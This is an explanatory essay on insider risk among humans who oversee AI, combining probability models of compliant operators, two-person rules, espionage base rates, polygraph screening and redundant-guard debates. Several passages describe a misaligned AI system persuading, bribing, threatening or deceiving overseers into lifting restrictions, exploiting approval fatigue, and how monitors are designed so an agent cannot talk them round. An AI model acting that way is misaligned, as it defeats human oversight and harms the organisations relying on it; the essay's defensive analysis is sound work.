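# Insider Threats and Large Human Workforces That Oversee AI

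## Why one compliant operator among many can be enough

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means having people watch, approve, correct or stop what an AI system does. The European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk uses, and companies depend on it when they let AI systems write software, run commands or work with confidential data. Insider threat, an older concept from security work, is the danger that someone an organisation trusts with access will use that access to harm it. This danger applies to human oversight wherever a person can lift a restriction on an AI system. A misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, may be unable to get past a restriction by itself, but it does not need to if someone with the right permissions will lift the restriction for it.

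Hiring more overseers improves security if they can stop the system, but weakens it if they can release it. In practice, the same person may be able to do both.

### Overseers, insiders and compliant operators

Few people who oversee AI have "overseer" in their job title. Programmers oversee an AI agent (a system that carries out a task through a series of its own actions) whenever it stops to ask them for permission. Analysts who read alerts from automated monitoring are also overseers, as are security engineers who decide which files and networks an agent can reach. Contractors do all of these jobs, and they also rate and correct the answers that models learn from. In *I'm Sorry Dave*, an essay on what personnel security can teach about AI, Martin and Mercer (2025) point out that this rating and correcting is often done by badly paid gig workers, and that little is known about their values.

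Using a system and overseeing it can be separate jobs. *Secure human oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, gives the example of a patient who talks to a mental-health chatbot while someone else watches the conversation for signs of danger. With programming agents, the same person does both jobs, and the number of overseers becomes very large. An Anthropic usage study covered about 235,000 people who used its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026.

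Most of those people can release very little, perhaps a command on their own machine. The risk depends on whether any one of them has sufficient access, meaning enough authority to cause the harm in question by acting alone. A programmer may have sufficient access to delete a team's files but far too little to copy a model out of the company that built it.

*Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. A narrower definition is more useful for counting failures: a person with authorised access who harms the organisation that granted it, intentionally or not. CISA's definition does not require malice either. Its examples include employees who ignore security updates as well as saboteurs, and contractors and vendors as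 well as permanent staff.

A compliant operator is an overseer who does what an AI system needs, whether because of persuasion, payment, threats, a false belief about the request, or inattention. In *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues (2025) classify the active attempts to gain compliance by what they change in the person. Payment and threats change incentives. Persuasion changes beliefs or values, through sound argument or appeals to emotion and bias. Deception creates a false belief, through a false statement or an omission. The paper also describes employees who side with an AI system because they sincerely believe they are doing right. Background checks for debts or a criminal record would not detect this motive.

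Inattention differs from the rest because the AI system doesn't have to attempt anything. By default, Claude Code asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these requests and that over time many stop looking closely at what they approve, which the company calls approval fatigue. Most requests are harmless and a perfectly careful user would accept most of them too, so the 93% is not an error rate. But users who approve nearly every request get little practice at refusing, and some let the system proceed without asking. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let about a fifth of their sessions run with automatic approval throughout, and that users grant more autonomy as they gain experience.

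Ditz and colleagues draw on earlier research to list four things an overseer needs: knowledge of the system, the power to intervene, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. Deception takes away knowledge, threats and fatigue take away self-control, and bribes corrupt intentions. None of the five routes removes the power to intervene, which is a problem because the compliant operator still has a working badge and a valid login.

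### Release by one person, or by several

An organisation can let any one of N people release an AI system alone, or it can require several of them to agree. The best-known version of the second arrangement is the two-person rule, which is used in handling nuclear weapons. It requires two authorised people to take part in an act, each able to notice and stop a wrong step by the other.

Start with release by one person. Write p for the per-person rate, meaning the chance that a given member of staff becomes an insider or compliant operator in a stated period, say a year. The chance that this person stays reliable is 1 − p. Suppose further that failures are independent, so that one person's failure makes no difference to anyone else's odds. Then the chance that all N people stay reliable is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, and the chance of at least one compliant operator is whatever remains:

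1 − (1 − p)^N

If each operator has a 1 in 10,000 chance (p) of complying, the chance that at least one complies is about 0.1% among ten people, 9.5% among a thousand, and 63% among ten thousand. The table adds a better and a worse workforce for comparison.

| People with sufficient access (N) | p = 1 in 100,000 | p = 1 in 10,000 | p = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
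| 1,000 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |

The same figures recur along the diagonals because the chance of having at least one compliant operator depends almost entirely on N × p, the expected number of compliant operators. While that product is small, the chance is roughly equal to it. When the product reaches 1, the chance is 63%. If each operator's risk is independent from year to year, a thousand people over ten years present the same risk as ten thousand people over one year.

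These values of p are illustrations. The base rate of espionage (how common it is in a whole population, before anything is known about the individual) gives one reference point for people with security clearances, but spying is a small part of what p covers, and inattention is surely far more common. The value of p also varies from person to person. If 999 people each have a p of 1 in 10,000, adding one colleague with a p of 5% raises the chance of at least one failure from 9.5% to 14%. That colleague adds as many expected failures as 500 of the others.

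N is the number that people most often get wrong. It counts only those with enough access to cause the particular harm, not everyone on the payroll. Consider a company with 5,000 employees, of whom 12 can lift a certain restriction. At p = 1 in 10,000, the chance of a compliant operator among the 12 is about 0.12%. If all 5,000 could lift it, the chance would be 39%. It is hard to be sure that the number really is 12. CISA's phrase "has or had" covers former employees, so one with a live account still counts, as does a vendor's technician with an administrator's password.

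Reducing the number of people with access can therefore lower the risk as much as making those people more reliable. Cutting N from 1,000 to 10 lowers the chance that at least one complies almost a hundredfold. To get the same result through screening, an organisation would have to make each of its thousand people about a hundred times more reliable.

### What a second person adds

A worse workforce, with N = 1,000 and p = 1 in 1,000, would have a 63% chance of containing somebody able and willing to release the system under the one-person design. If release instead requires two people, assigned at random to each decision, and their failures are independent, the chance that both are compromised is 1/1,000 × 1/1,000, or one in a million. This large improvement costs one more salary per decision.

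The chance that at least two of the same thousand people are compromised is much less reassuring, at about 26%. The chance that none are compromised is 36.8%, and the chance that exactly one is compromised is also 36.8%, which leaves about 26% for two or more.

Both figures are correct, and which one applies depends on who picks the pair. A thousand people form 499,500 possible pairs. If exactly two of them are compromised, a random draw pairs those two about once in half a million decisions. An organisation that makes 10,000 such decisions a year would have only about a 2% chance of pairing them at least once that year. But if employees can choose who countersigns, as programmers often can when they ask a colleague to review their code, two compromised people who know about each other can work together, which security specialists call collusion. The 26% figure is then the relevant one, because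 the one-in-a-million figure assumes that pairs are drawn at random.

Human insiders have trouble finding each other because each must risk exposure to find out whether the other is willing. So 26% is closer to an upper bound than a forecast. An AI system that deals with both people might reduce that difficulty, though, and a defender who lets staff choose their own partners is relying on it not to. The defender can avoid relying on this if someone outside the group assigns partners at random.

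### When people fail together

The one-in-a-million figure came from multiplying two 1-in-1,000 chances, which is valid only if the failures are independent. Suppose instead that a common cause, an influence that makes several people fail together, leads the second person to fail 10% of the time when the first has failed. The chance that both people in an assigned pair are compromised is then 1/1,000 × 1/10, or 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times higher than if their failures were independent.

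Suppose that something goes badly wrong at the organisation in 1 year out of 100, that each of the two people has a 10% chance of failing in such a year, and that neither fails in any other year. Each person's average failure rate is still 1 in 1,000. But the second check has lost most of its value because both are likelier to fail in the same years, and an audit of individual records would not show this.

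In the same example, the one-person design fails less often. At least one of the thousand people now fails in only about 1% of years, down from 63%, because the failures are concentrated in bad years, when around a hundred people fail at once. For a fixed p, then, a common cause makes the design in which anyone can release the system safer, and the one in which several must agree much less safe. In real workplaces, even the one-person design is unlikely to benefit, since a new common cause will usually add to the failures that people already had and so raise p.

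Engineers who assess nuclear plants have dealt with this for decades. One of their standard methods, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), adjusts the estimated chance of a second human error according to how strongly it depends on the first. *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, by Yang and Park, describes the technique's five levels of dependence, from zero to complete, each with its own equation. For someone who would almost never err alone, the equations give an error rate of about 5% at low dependence and about 14% at moderate dependence, so the 10% above is a fairly mild assumption, although the equations are for operating mistakes and nobody has fitted them to bribery. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, applies similar reasoning to equipment. When one of several redundant components has a deficiency, its analysts adjust the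 estimated chance that the others share it, and in the regulator's experience this shared potential is often a substantial part of the risk. An organisation that finds one compliant operator has good reason to adjust its estimate for the rest of the team in the same way.

Overseers can be influenced by the same manager, deadline, training course, or misleading summary written by the system they are supposed to check. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI agents also gradually wears down the attention and skill that oversight requires. Their position paper draws on research into automation and does not measure how often two overseers miss the same thing. If they are right, though, the decline would affect everyone who works with the same tools, and hiring a second reviewer from the same office would not undo it.

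### How an AI system differs from a human recruiter

Most of what security services know about people who change sides concerns human recruiters, such as foreign intelligence officers or criminals. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) break an AI system's influence on a person into three steps that fit a human recruiter equally well. The recruiter must be in contact with the person, make an attempt, and succeed. The first step is hard for a foreign intelligence officer, who has to find someone with access and arrange to meet them without being noticed, and can therefore work on only a few targets at a time.

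An AI system may already talk to all the staff every day. According to Anthropic, Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) reports that the GenAI.mil platform has more than 1.3 million users in the US military. Dassanayake and colleagues expect similar use inside AI companies by people in many roles and at every level of seniority. Rates of human espionage therefore need careful handling as estimates of p, because most people with access never met a recruiter. How much higher p would be if everyone had met one is unknown, and depends on whether a given AI system tries to recruit people and how good it is at recruiting them.

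The second difference is that many instances of one model can run at once. Because they have the same training, they probably have the same inclinations, and all of them may try the same approach on their overseers. The overseers' errors would then share a cause, so an argument or false claim that works on one overseer is more likely than usual to work on the colleague assigned to check that overseer's decision.

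A large workforce also contains many honest people who might report an approach, which works against the machine. Suppose each person approached complies with probability c and reports with probability r, one report is enough to end the attempt, and approaches come one after another. The chance that somebody complies before anybody reports is then at most c/(c + r), however many people there are. With c at 1 in 1,000 and r at one half, that is 0.2%. If only 1 person in 100 reports, it rises to 9%, and with no reporting at all, the chance for a workforce of 1,000 returns to 63%. Levy and colleagues raise the related possibility that a bad argument for a dangerous decision may make the overseer more suspicious.

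Reporting gives this protection only if people recognise the approach for what it is and the report arrives in time. People who are deceived or inattentive do not recognise it. When many copies act simultaneously, a report about one of them is worth much less unless it quickly leads to all of them being halted.

Defenders can also control how an AI system communicates with staff, which they can rarely do with spies. An employer cannot listen in when an employee meets a stranger in a bar, but it can record what its AI system writes to staff. Dassanayake and colleagues propose monitoring those conversations and paraphrasing messages before an employee reads them. Anthropic took a stricter approach with its automated approver for Claude Code's actions. Human approvers usually read the agent's prose, but this approver sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, so that the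 agent cannot talk it into a bad decision.

### Where the attention has gone

Most recent writing on AI and insiders treats the AI system itself, rather than a human operator, as the insider. An early example is *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a January 2025 commentary by Martin and Mercer for RUSI, a London defence think tank. They define an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways, and observe that the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person". They also complain that security practitioners mostly do not think about AI and that AI experts mostly do not think about insider risk. Pistillo and colleagues apply the idea to US government policy. They argue that official definitions of insider risk depend on authorised access and harmful action, witting or unwitting, and that AI models on classified networks now meet both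 criteria, although existing programmes cover only people.

There is good reason to start with AI agents rather than human insiders. Google DeepMind's *GDM AI Control Roadmap* (2026) puts insiders at under 0.1% of human employees, whereas close to all of a company's AI agents could be untrustworthy.

Human staff appear in this literature, but usually in a different role. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) considers employees and contractors who might steal, misuse or tamper with a model, so the model is either the target or the tool. CISA revised its insider threat guide in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Updates Insider Threat Guide*, the new material on AI covers its use to manipulate or deceive but does not assess its role in insider incidents more broadly.

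Discussions of insider threats and of AI oversight tend to overlook the overseer whom an AI system wins over. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compares a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use) for a fictional company, RobotCorp, with British government guidance on human insiders. The safety case assumed that the AI was misaligned and relied on monitoring and controls to catch it. The researchers were surprised that it left out the possibility that the AI might exert a malign influence over the company's employees.

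Levy and colleagues find the same assumption in technical work on controlling untrusted AI, which treats human oversight as scarce but reliable. They asked eight researchers to rank five scenarios in which an AI system persuades someone at an AI company, including an engineer who approves flawed code and an analyst who suppresses security alerts. Nearly every scenario came first on one researcher's list and last on another's. Much of the disagreement was about how well AI persuasion would work on such people, and therefore about the size of p.

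## How rare spies are among cleared Americans, and how well screening finds them

Those eight researchers had little evidence about how often AI systems win over company staff, but evidence about human spies goes back much further. After a run of spy arrests in 1985, the US Defense Department set up the Defense Personnel and Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which keeps a database of Americans who spied or tried to. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) describes the 209 people in it. Courts convicted most of them. The others defected, died, received immunity or otherwise escaped conviction, but there was clear evidence that they had spied or tried to.

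Herbig could establish how 207 of the known spies began. Of these, 120 (58%) volunteered and 87 (42%) were recruited, 30 by friends or relatives and 57 by a foreign intelligence service. The volunteers' most common first step was to contact a foreign embassy, even though the press had widely reported that the FBI watches the entrances of the embassies they were most likely to contact. Because most of these spies volunteered, a shortage of recruiters explains only part of why spying is rare. Similarly, people might offer to help an AI system that never asked anyone for help.

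Money was the main motive for 102 of the 209 spies, about half. Another 52 had divided loyalties, meaning they put a different country or cause ahead of the United States. Of the rest, 27 resented their treatment, usually at work, 19 wanted to please someone, and four wanted thrills or recognition. Coercion was the main motive in only five cases, all of which began before 1980. Herbig's team had to judge motives from published sources, and she warns that spies tend to describe their motives in a flattering way once caught. Still, the change over time is large. Money was the main motive for 63% of those who began spying in the 1980s and 37% of those who began later. Over the same periods, the share with divided loyalties, which checks for debts do not reveal, rose from 18% to 35%.

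### From 209 cases to a yearly rate

A per-person rate of spying is most naturally calculated among people with security clearances. Of the 209 spies in the database, 138 held a clearance when they began spying, 62 did not, and the status of nine is unknown. The database spans 69 years, so the cleared spies average two a year.

The size of the cleared population has varied. In Stanford News' *Insider threats often go undetected in high-security organizations, Stanford scholar finds*, the political scientist Scott Sagan cites an official count of 5.1 million in 2014. Two spies a year would be 1 in about 2.5 million people if the population had always been that large, or 1 in a million if it had averaged only 2 million. A reasonable rough value of p for known espionage is therefore between those two rates. By the formula for one insider among many, a thousand cleared people would have at most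 a 0.1% chance of producing a known spy in a given year.

The rate was well above that average in the 1980s, when fifty cleared people began spying. That is five a year, compared with about one and a half a year before and after that decade. Many of the additional spies were young enlisted servicemen who wanted money and were bad at espionage. Only 61% of the people who began in the 1980s passed any information, compared with 91% of those who began earlier. An organisation that had based its expectations on the 1960s and 1970s would have underestimated the number of new spies by a factor of about three.

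Herbig has no doubt that undetected spies exist. Counting them would raise the rate, but nobody knows how many there are. If the authorities discover only one spy in ten, the true rate is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 250,000 a year. Long delays before discovery also make recent years look better than they were. Cuba recruited Marta Velazquez in 1983, before she became a government lawyer, and the FBI learned of her only in 2002. Kendall Myers of the State Department and his wife Gwendolyn spied for Cuba for 30 years before their arrest in 2009. Herbig finds it heartening that the share of spies who lasted five years or more fell from 37% in the earliest group to 18% in the latest. Some of that fall must be an artefact, because nobody who began after 2010 could have lasted five years by 2015, and spies who are still at work undetected are not in the database.

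The definition of espionage affects the count as much. Herbig includes leaks to the press, unregistered work for foreign governments, breaches of export controls and theft of trade secrets. These made up about 5% of cases before 1990 and 22% afterwards, partly because prosecutors began to treat more of them as espionage. *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration* (Nowrasteh, 2021) uses a broader count and identifies 1,485 spies who targeted the government or private organisations on US soil between 1990 and 2019. That is about 50 a year, nearly 20 times Herbig's yearly figure since 1990. But it can't be used to calculate a rate for cleared Americans, because the count isn't limited to Americans or to people with access to government secrets.

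For an AI company, then, one in a million is a fair guess at only a small part of p, and it is based on people who had been vetted and faced prison if caught.

### Why a fairly accurate test flags mostly loyal people

Screening has to find these few people among many others. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which reviewed the science for the US government, explains why this is difficult. In a polygraph test, an examiner asks questions while a machine records heart rate and other bodily signs, then uses those signs to infer whether the person is lying. In a criminal inquiry, the examiner can ask about something specific, such as whether someone took a certain file home yesterday. Screening usually has no such incident to ask about, so the questions are general, and even an honest person may be unsure of the right answer.

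The council imagined 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. It assumed a test with an accuracy index of 0.90, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection scores 1. The council considered this better than the research gives reason to expect. Whoever runs the test must still choose a threshold for how suspicious a result has to be before the person fails.

If the threshold is strict enough to fail 80% of spies, eight of the 10 spies fail and two pass. About 16% of the 9,990 loyal employees, or 1,598 people, also fail. Eight of the 1,606 people who fail are spies, so someone who fails has about a 0.5% chance of being a spy. Investigators would have to clear about 200 loyal employees for each spy they found.

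A lenient threshold cuts false alarms to about 0.4% of loyal employees, or 39 people, but it catches only two of the ten spies, and the other eight keep their access.

| Among 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies | Strict threshold | Lenient threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 | 2 |
| Spies who pass | 2 | 8 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 |
| Chance that a person who fails is a spy | 0.5% | 4.9% |
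| Chance that a person who passes is a spy | 0.02% | 0.08% |

The lenient test classifies more than 99.5% of employees correctly, which sounds excellent. Passing everybody without a test would classify 99.9% correctly.

The same calculation works for any screening method. Write b for the base rate, s for the share of spies who fail and f for the share of loyal people who fail. The chance that a person who fails is a spy is then:

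b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

When b is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless f is tiny too. For spies to make up half of those who fail at the strict threshold, the test could fail only eight loyal employees instead of 1,598, so its false alarm rate would have to be 200 times lower.

The council's base rate of 1 in 1,000 is high. A rate of 1 spy per 100,000 cleared people at any one time would already allow for several undetected spies for each known one. At that rate, finding eight of ten spies would mean testing a million people and putting about 160,000 loyal ones under suspicion, or 20,000 for each spy found. Software that scores employees' behaviour on a network has the same problem.

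Doctors deal with this problem by following a cheap test with a better one, but the council found no better test to follow the polygraph. Repeating the polygraph may not help much, because its errors probably aren't independent. A loyal employee who is anxious the first time is likely to be anxious the second time, and a spy who has learned to beat the test once can do so again. If the errors were independent, a second round at the strict threshold would cut the 1,598 loyal suspects to about 256 and still catch six of the spies.

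Real tests are also likely to perform worse than the example. The council based its accuracy estimates on 57 studies. Most were weak, and all tested people about specific incidents, typically mock crimes. The council concluded that the polygraph was not accurate enough for federal agencies to rely on in screening employees.

### Spies who passed, and one who did not

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow, is one of only four people in Herbig's data who made a million dollars or more from espionage. He passed polygraph tests while he was spying, and Bunn and Sagan cite this in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* when they warn managers against relying on vetting. Cuba prepared its agents for polygraphs. Velazquez and Ana Montes, whom Velazquez had recruited, took practice tests when they trained there in 1985. Montes then spied for about 17 years and became the Defense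 Intelligence Agency's top intelligence official on Cuba.

A polygraph did help catch Harold Nicholson, a CIA officer who began selling secrets to Russia in June 1994. He did not pass a routine test in October 1995. The agency didn't treat the result as proof, but it led to surveillance and an investigation of his travel and finances. By the time the authorities arrested him in November 1996, he had given the Russians the names of all the CIA trainees he had worked with. The council recommends using a failed test this way, as a reason to investigate further and never as sufficient grounds for action against an employee.

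Background checks have a different weakness in that people can change after passing them. Sagan told Stanford News that they are "like snapshots, not portraits". Leonid Smirnov was a trusted, longtime employee of a Russian nuclear facility when he stole 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from it in 1992. Even a better polygraph test in January would not identify an overseer whom an AI system persuades in June, because the overseer would have nothing to hide yet.

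A correct screening decision doesn't help if access doesn't depend on it. Randy Jeffries lost his clearance when he lost his job as an FBI clerk, and he had spent several years in drug rehabilitation. He then became a messenger for a company that transcribed classified testimony for Congress. The company had lied to government auditors about its security, and it let him help destroy secret papers even though he had no clearance. Within about two months he had taken a pile of them home and given samples to the Soviets. A count of clearance holders would have left him out, although he had enough access to spy.

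### Red flags that colleagues saw and did not report

Colleagues see far more of a person than any examiner does, but this can achieve little when they don't report what they see, as the case of Jack Teixeira shows. Teixeira was a 21-year-old airman in the 102nd Intelligence Wing of the Massachusetts Air National Guard. He shared top-secret documents, including intelligence on the war in Ukraine, with a group on Discord, an online chat service. The authorities arrested him in April 2023, and he pleaded guilty the following year.

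The Secretary of the Air Force ordered an investigation of the unit, separate from the criminal case, and the U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure* announced its outcome in December 2023. The inspector general found that members of the unit knew of as many as four occasions on which Teixeira had behaved suspiciously, because he repeatedly sought out intelligence. Stars and Stripes (2023) reports that the investigation found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was passing the intelligence on.

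Three people who knew more than the rest understood that they had a duty to report specific information about Teixeira to security officials and intentionally did not, according to the findings that Task & Purpose quotes. The inspector general said they held back because they feared the officials would overreact. He also concluded that a report from any one of them would probably have shortened the leaks by several months.

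The three worked in the same unit and shared the same worry about what security officials would do, which made it much more likely that all of them would stay silent. If each had independently had an even chance of reporting, all three would have stayed silent only one time in eight.

The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from a staff sergeant to a colonel. WBUR's *Air Force disciplines 15 in connection to Teixeira case* (2023) reports penalties ranging from removal from command to punishment under military law without a trial. The Air Force also gave the intelligence group's mission to other units.

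Bunn and Sagan describe a more extreme case of the same silence. Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in Texas in 2009. For years he had defended suicide bombers and Osama bin Laden in front of colleagues and superiors, yet all his official evaluations were positive. Removing an officer was slow and troublesome, the army was short of people with his rank and specialty, and some officers feared that disciplining a Muslim for his opinions would look like discrimination. He was also about to transfer to another base, where others would be responsible for him. Two offices of an FBI-led task force knew he was writing to a foreign terrorist, but each believed the other was monitoring the messages.

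In a milder case, Sharif Mobley worked at five American nuclear plants before Yemen arrested him in 2010 over alleged links to al-Qaeda. He called non-Muslim colleagues "infidels" and talked to fellow union members about a coming holy war. The rules required workers to report suspicious behaviour, but apparently none of those union members did. Bunn and Sagan do not suggest that he damaged any of the plants.

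Bunn and Sagan report that, in a study of sabotage against computer systems in critical infrastructure, 97% of the insiders had worried supervisors or colleagues before they attacked, and their organisations had ignored the signs. The study looked back at known saboteurs, and colleagues remember odd behaviour more readily after an attack, so the figure doesn't show that paying attention would catch 97% of saboteurs.

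When colleagues' concerns are used to predict who will become a saboteur, most of the people flagged will be harmless, as with the polygraph. Suppose one of 10,000 employees is a future saboteur, and that he and 5% of the others worry a colleague at some point in the year. About 500 harmless employees would then raise concern, and the chance that any given worrying employee is the saboteur would be about 1 in 500. But a report from a colleague is more useful than a failed polygraph because somebody can check it. A manager can ask why an airman is reading intelligence that he doesn't need, and can limit his access in the meantime without accusing him of anything. Teixeira's colleagues kept quiet because they feared that security officials would overreact instead of checking first.

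### The case for screening

Screening may still partly explain why the rate of espionage is as low as one in a million, since everyone in that population had already passed it. Nobody can test this by giving the same secrets to several million unvetted people and comparing the rates.

The National Research Council thought polygraph programmes probably deter some violations, discourage some unsuitable applicants and lead some people to confess. It noted that these benefits come from people's belief in the test, however accurate it is. That makes the benefits fragile, and the same belief can do harm if managers neglect other precautions because everyone has passed.

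Some spies can be caught early. In 1985 Edward Buchanan, a student in Air Force training, offered to sell secrets to East Germany and the Soviet Union. He had none yet, but planned to start spying once he received his top-secret clearance. Air Force investigators caught him in a sting before that happened. Counterintelligence agents deserve more of the credit than the clearance process, though the wait for his clearance kept him from getting secrets.

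### Continuous vetting

The American government has been trying to fix the problem that screening is only a snapshot. It used to reinvestigate people with top-secret clearances about every five years and relied heavily on them to report changes in between. The case of Benjamin Bishop, a contractor at the US Pacific Command who was passing secrets to a Chinese graduate student, shows how weak this arrangement was. He had to disclose his relationship with her, and he listed her on the form but altered her name to look like a man's.

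Continuous vetting replaces the review every five years with constant automated record checks, and investigators follow up on the results. This change is largely complete for people in national security posts. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most federal background investigations. It estimates that it now discovers problems three years earlier for high-risk posts and seven years earlier for moderate-risk ones, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*.

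Much of the first gain comes from the review schedule. When reviews happen every five years, a problem that arises at a random time goes unreviewed for two and a half years on average. Earlier warning is still valuable, since an employee in financial trouble may accept help in the first year and a bribe in the third. But the gain reflects how quickly the system finds problems that appear in records, not how many future insiders leave no such trace. What Teixeira's colleagues knew would have reached the system only if one of them had reported it.

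The checks produce about 1.13 new alerts that need action per 100 people each quarter, or roughly 4.5 a year. Even if espionage is ten times as common as the known cases suggest, there are at least 4,500 alerts for every new spy. Each alert points to something in a record that an investigator can verify, unlike a false alarm from a polygraph. Most of the benefit probably comes from dealing with ordinary problems before they grow.

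That depends on someone having time to investigate. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* for the third quarter of the 2026 fiscal year shows that the number of alerts awaiting investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in three months. ExecutiveGov reports that contractors, who make up about a quarter of those enrolled, have complained that unresolved alerts stop some of their staff from moving to new jobs, and that DCSA has had trouble reaching some of the people the alerts are about. An employer that adds monitoring without hiring more investigators can expect a similar backlog, in which any dangerous cases wait along with the routine ones.

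The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, surveyed 45 departments and agencies, and most of them credited continuous vetting with reducing risk, saving money or bringing some other benefit, according to a news story reposted by the National Association of Federal Veterinarians. Those are opinions, and the official statistics are too unreliable to check them well. ClearanceJobs reports that a later GAO review of seven agencies, which cover more than 90% of cleared federal personnel, found much of the clearance data incomplete or inaccurate. The GAO judged 86% of the figures on processing times to be wrong, a third of them by more than 20%.

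## Whether more guards make a nuclear plant safer

Besides screening people to make each one more reliable, organisations often respond to danger by putting more people on watch. Immediately after the attacks of September 11, 2001, emergency efforts began to place more security forces at American nuclear sites, and experts urged Congress to add still more. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan warned that this could make the sites less safe. The journal Risk Analysis published his article with a reply, *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004), by Matthew Bunn, the Harvard researcher who later wrote the guide to insider threats with him. They were arguing about armed guards, but any organisation with many overseers faces the same question of whether a bigger staff keeps insiders in check or supplies more of them.

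### How extra guards can backfire

Engineers often add spare components so that a system keeps working when one fails, which they call redundancy. Sagan's first objection is that an extra component can introduce a new way for several components to fail at once, from the same cause.

His example, which Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints, is an aircraft engine. He assumed that 40% of engine failures are violent enough to destroy the other engines too, for instance by starting a fire. Suppose each engine has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a flight. An aircraft with one engine then has a 0.10% chance of losing all power. A second engine lowers this to 0.08%, because the aircraft can fly on the other engine after the 60% of failures that stay contained. A third raises it to 0.12%, because two engines already protect against almost all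 contained failures and the third could also start a fire. According to Sagan, Boeing used a similar analysis when it gave its 777 two engines instead of three or more. In a guard force, the equivalent of the fire is a guard who works for the attackers.

Sagan's second objection is shirking. Unlike engines, guards know about each other, and someone who believes that others are watching may watch less carefully. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that this happened with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because switches were installed upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. If 100 reviewers each had an independent 5% chance of noticing the mistake, the chance that all of them would miss it was less than 1%. So either each reviewer's chance was much smaller than 5%, or something caused them all to miss it. Norman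 thinks fewer reviewers would have been more likely to catch the mistake, but a single crash is not enough evidence to establish that.

Shirking and a common cause are also hard to tell apart in the 2012 break-in at Y-12, a nuclear weapons site in Tennessee. An 82-year-old nun and two other protesters crossed four fences and set off several alarms. Bunn and Sagan report that nobody checked until the protesters had spent some time hammering on the wall of a building that held weapons-grade uranium. Guards inside heard the noise and assumed it was construction work, although it was before dawn. Each guard may have left the problem to somebody else. But a new alarm system had been producing ten times as many false alarms as the old one, and the cameras for checking them had been broken for months, so every guard had the same reason to ignore an alarm.

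The third objection is overcompensation, which means taking more risks because a system seems safer. Sagan blames it for the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Four senior managers at Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, at first wanted to postpone the launch because cold weather might stop a seal from working. They changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a backup seal, but the cold affected both seals. This example is contested, because other explanations emphasise pressure to launch on time or an engineering culture that had grown used to accepting risks. A company would make the same mistake if it gave its AI agents wider permissions because it had hired more people to watch them.

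### How much shirking it takes

In Sagan's model of shirking, as Bunn describes it, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each added guard takes 15 percentage points from everyone's effectiveness. Two guards are therefore 60% effective each, three are 45% effective, and six are useless. The force succeeds if at least one guard does. If the guards succeed or fail independently, its chance of success follows the formula for at least one compliant operator, with each guard's effectiveness (e) in place of p:

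1 − (1 − e)^n

For two guards, the figure is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4, or 84%. It falls to 83% for three guards, 76% for four, 56% for five and 0% for six.

Bunn then multiplied everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 for each added guard instead of subtracting 15 points, so each newcomer takes away 15% of what is left. He also tried a milder multiplier of 0.95. The table compares these assumptions with a force in which nobody shirks.

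| Guards | No shirking | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 94% | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 98% | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | over 99.9% | 0% | 91% | 99% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 0% | 85% | 99.8% |
| 20 | over 99.9% | 0% | 50% | 99.9% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 0% | 1% | 96% |
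| 100 | over 99.9% | 0% | under 0.1% | 37% |

The best size for the force is two guards in Sagan's version, five with a multiplier of 0.85 and about 16 with 0.95. Bunn also tried a model in which guards at first make each other more effective. A lone guard is 10% effective at protecting a large site, and each added guard multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 1.2 until there are ten guards, after which each guard's effectiveness slowly declines. In this model, the force as a whole is 69% effective with five guards and over 99% effective with nine.

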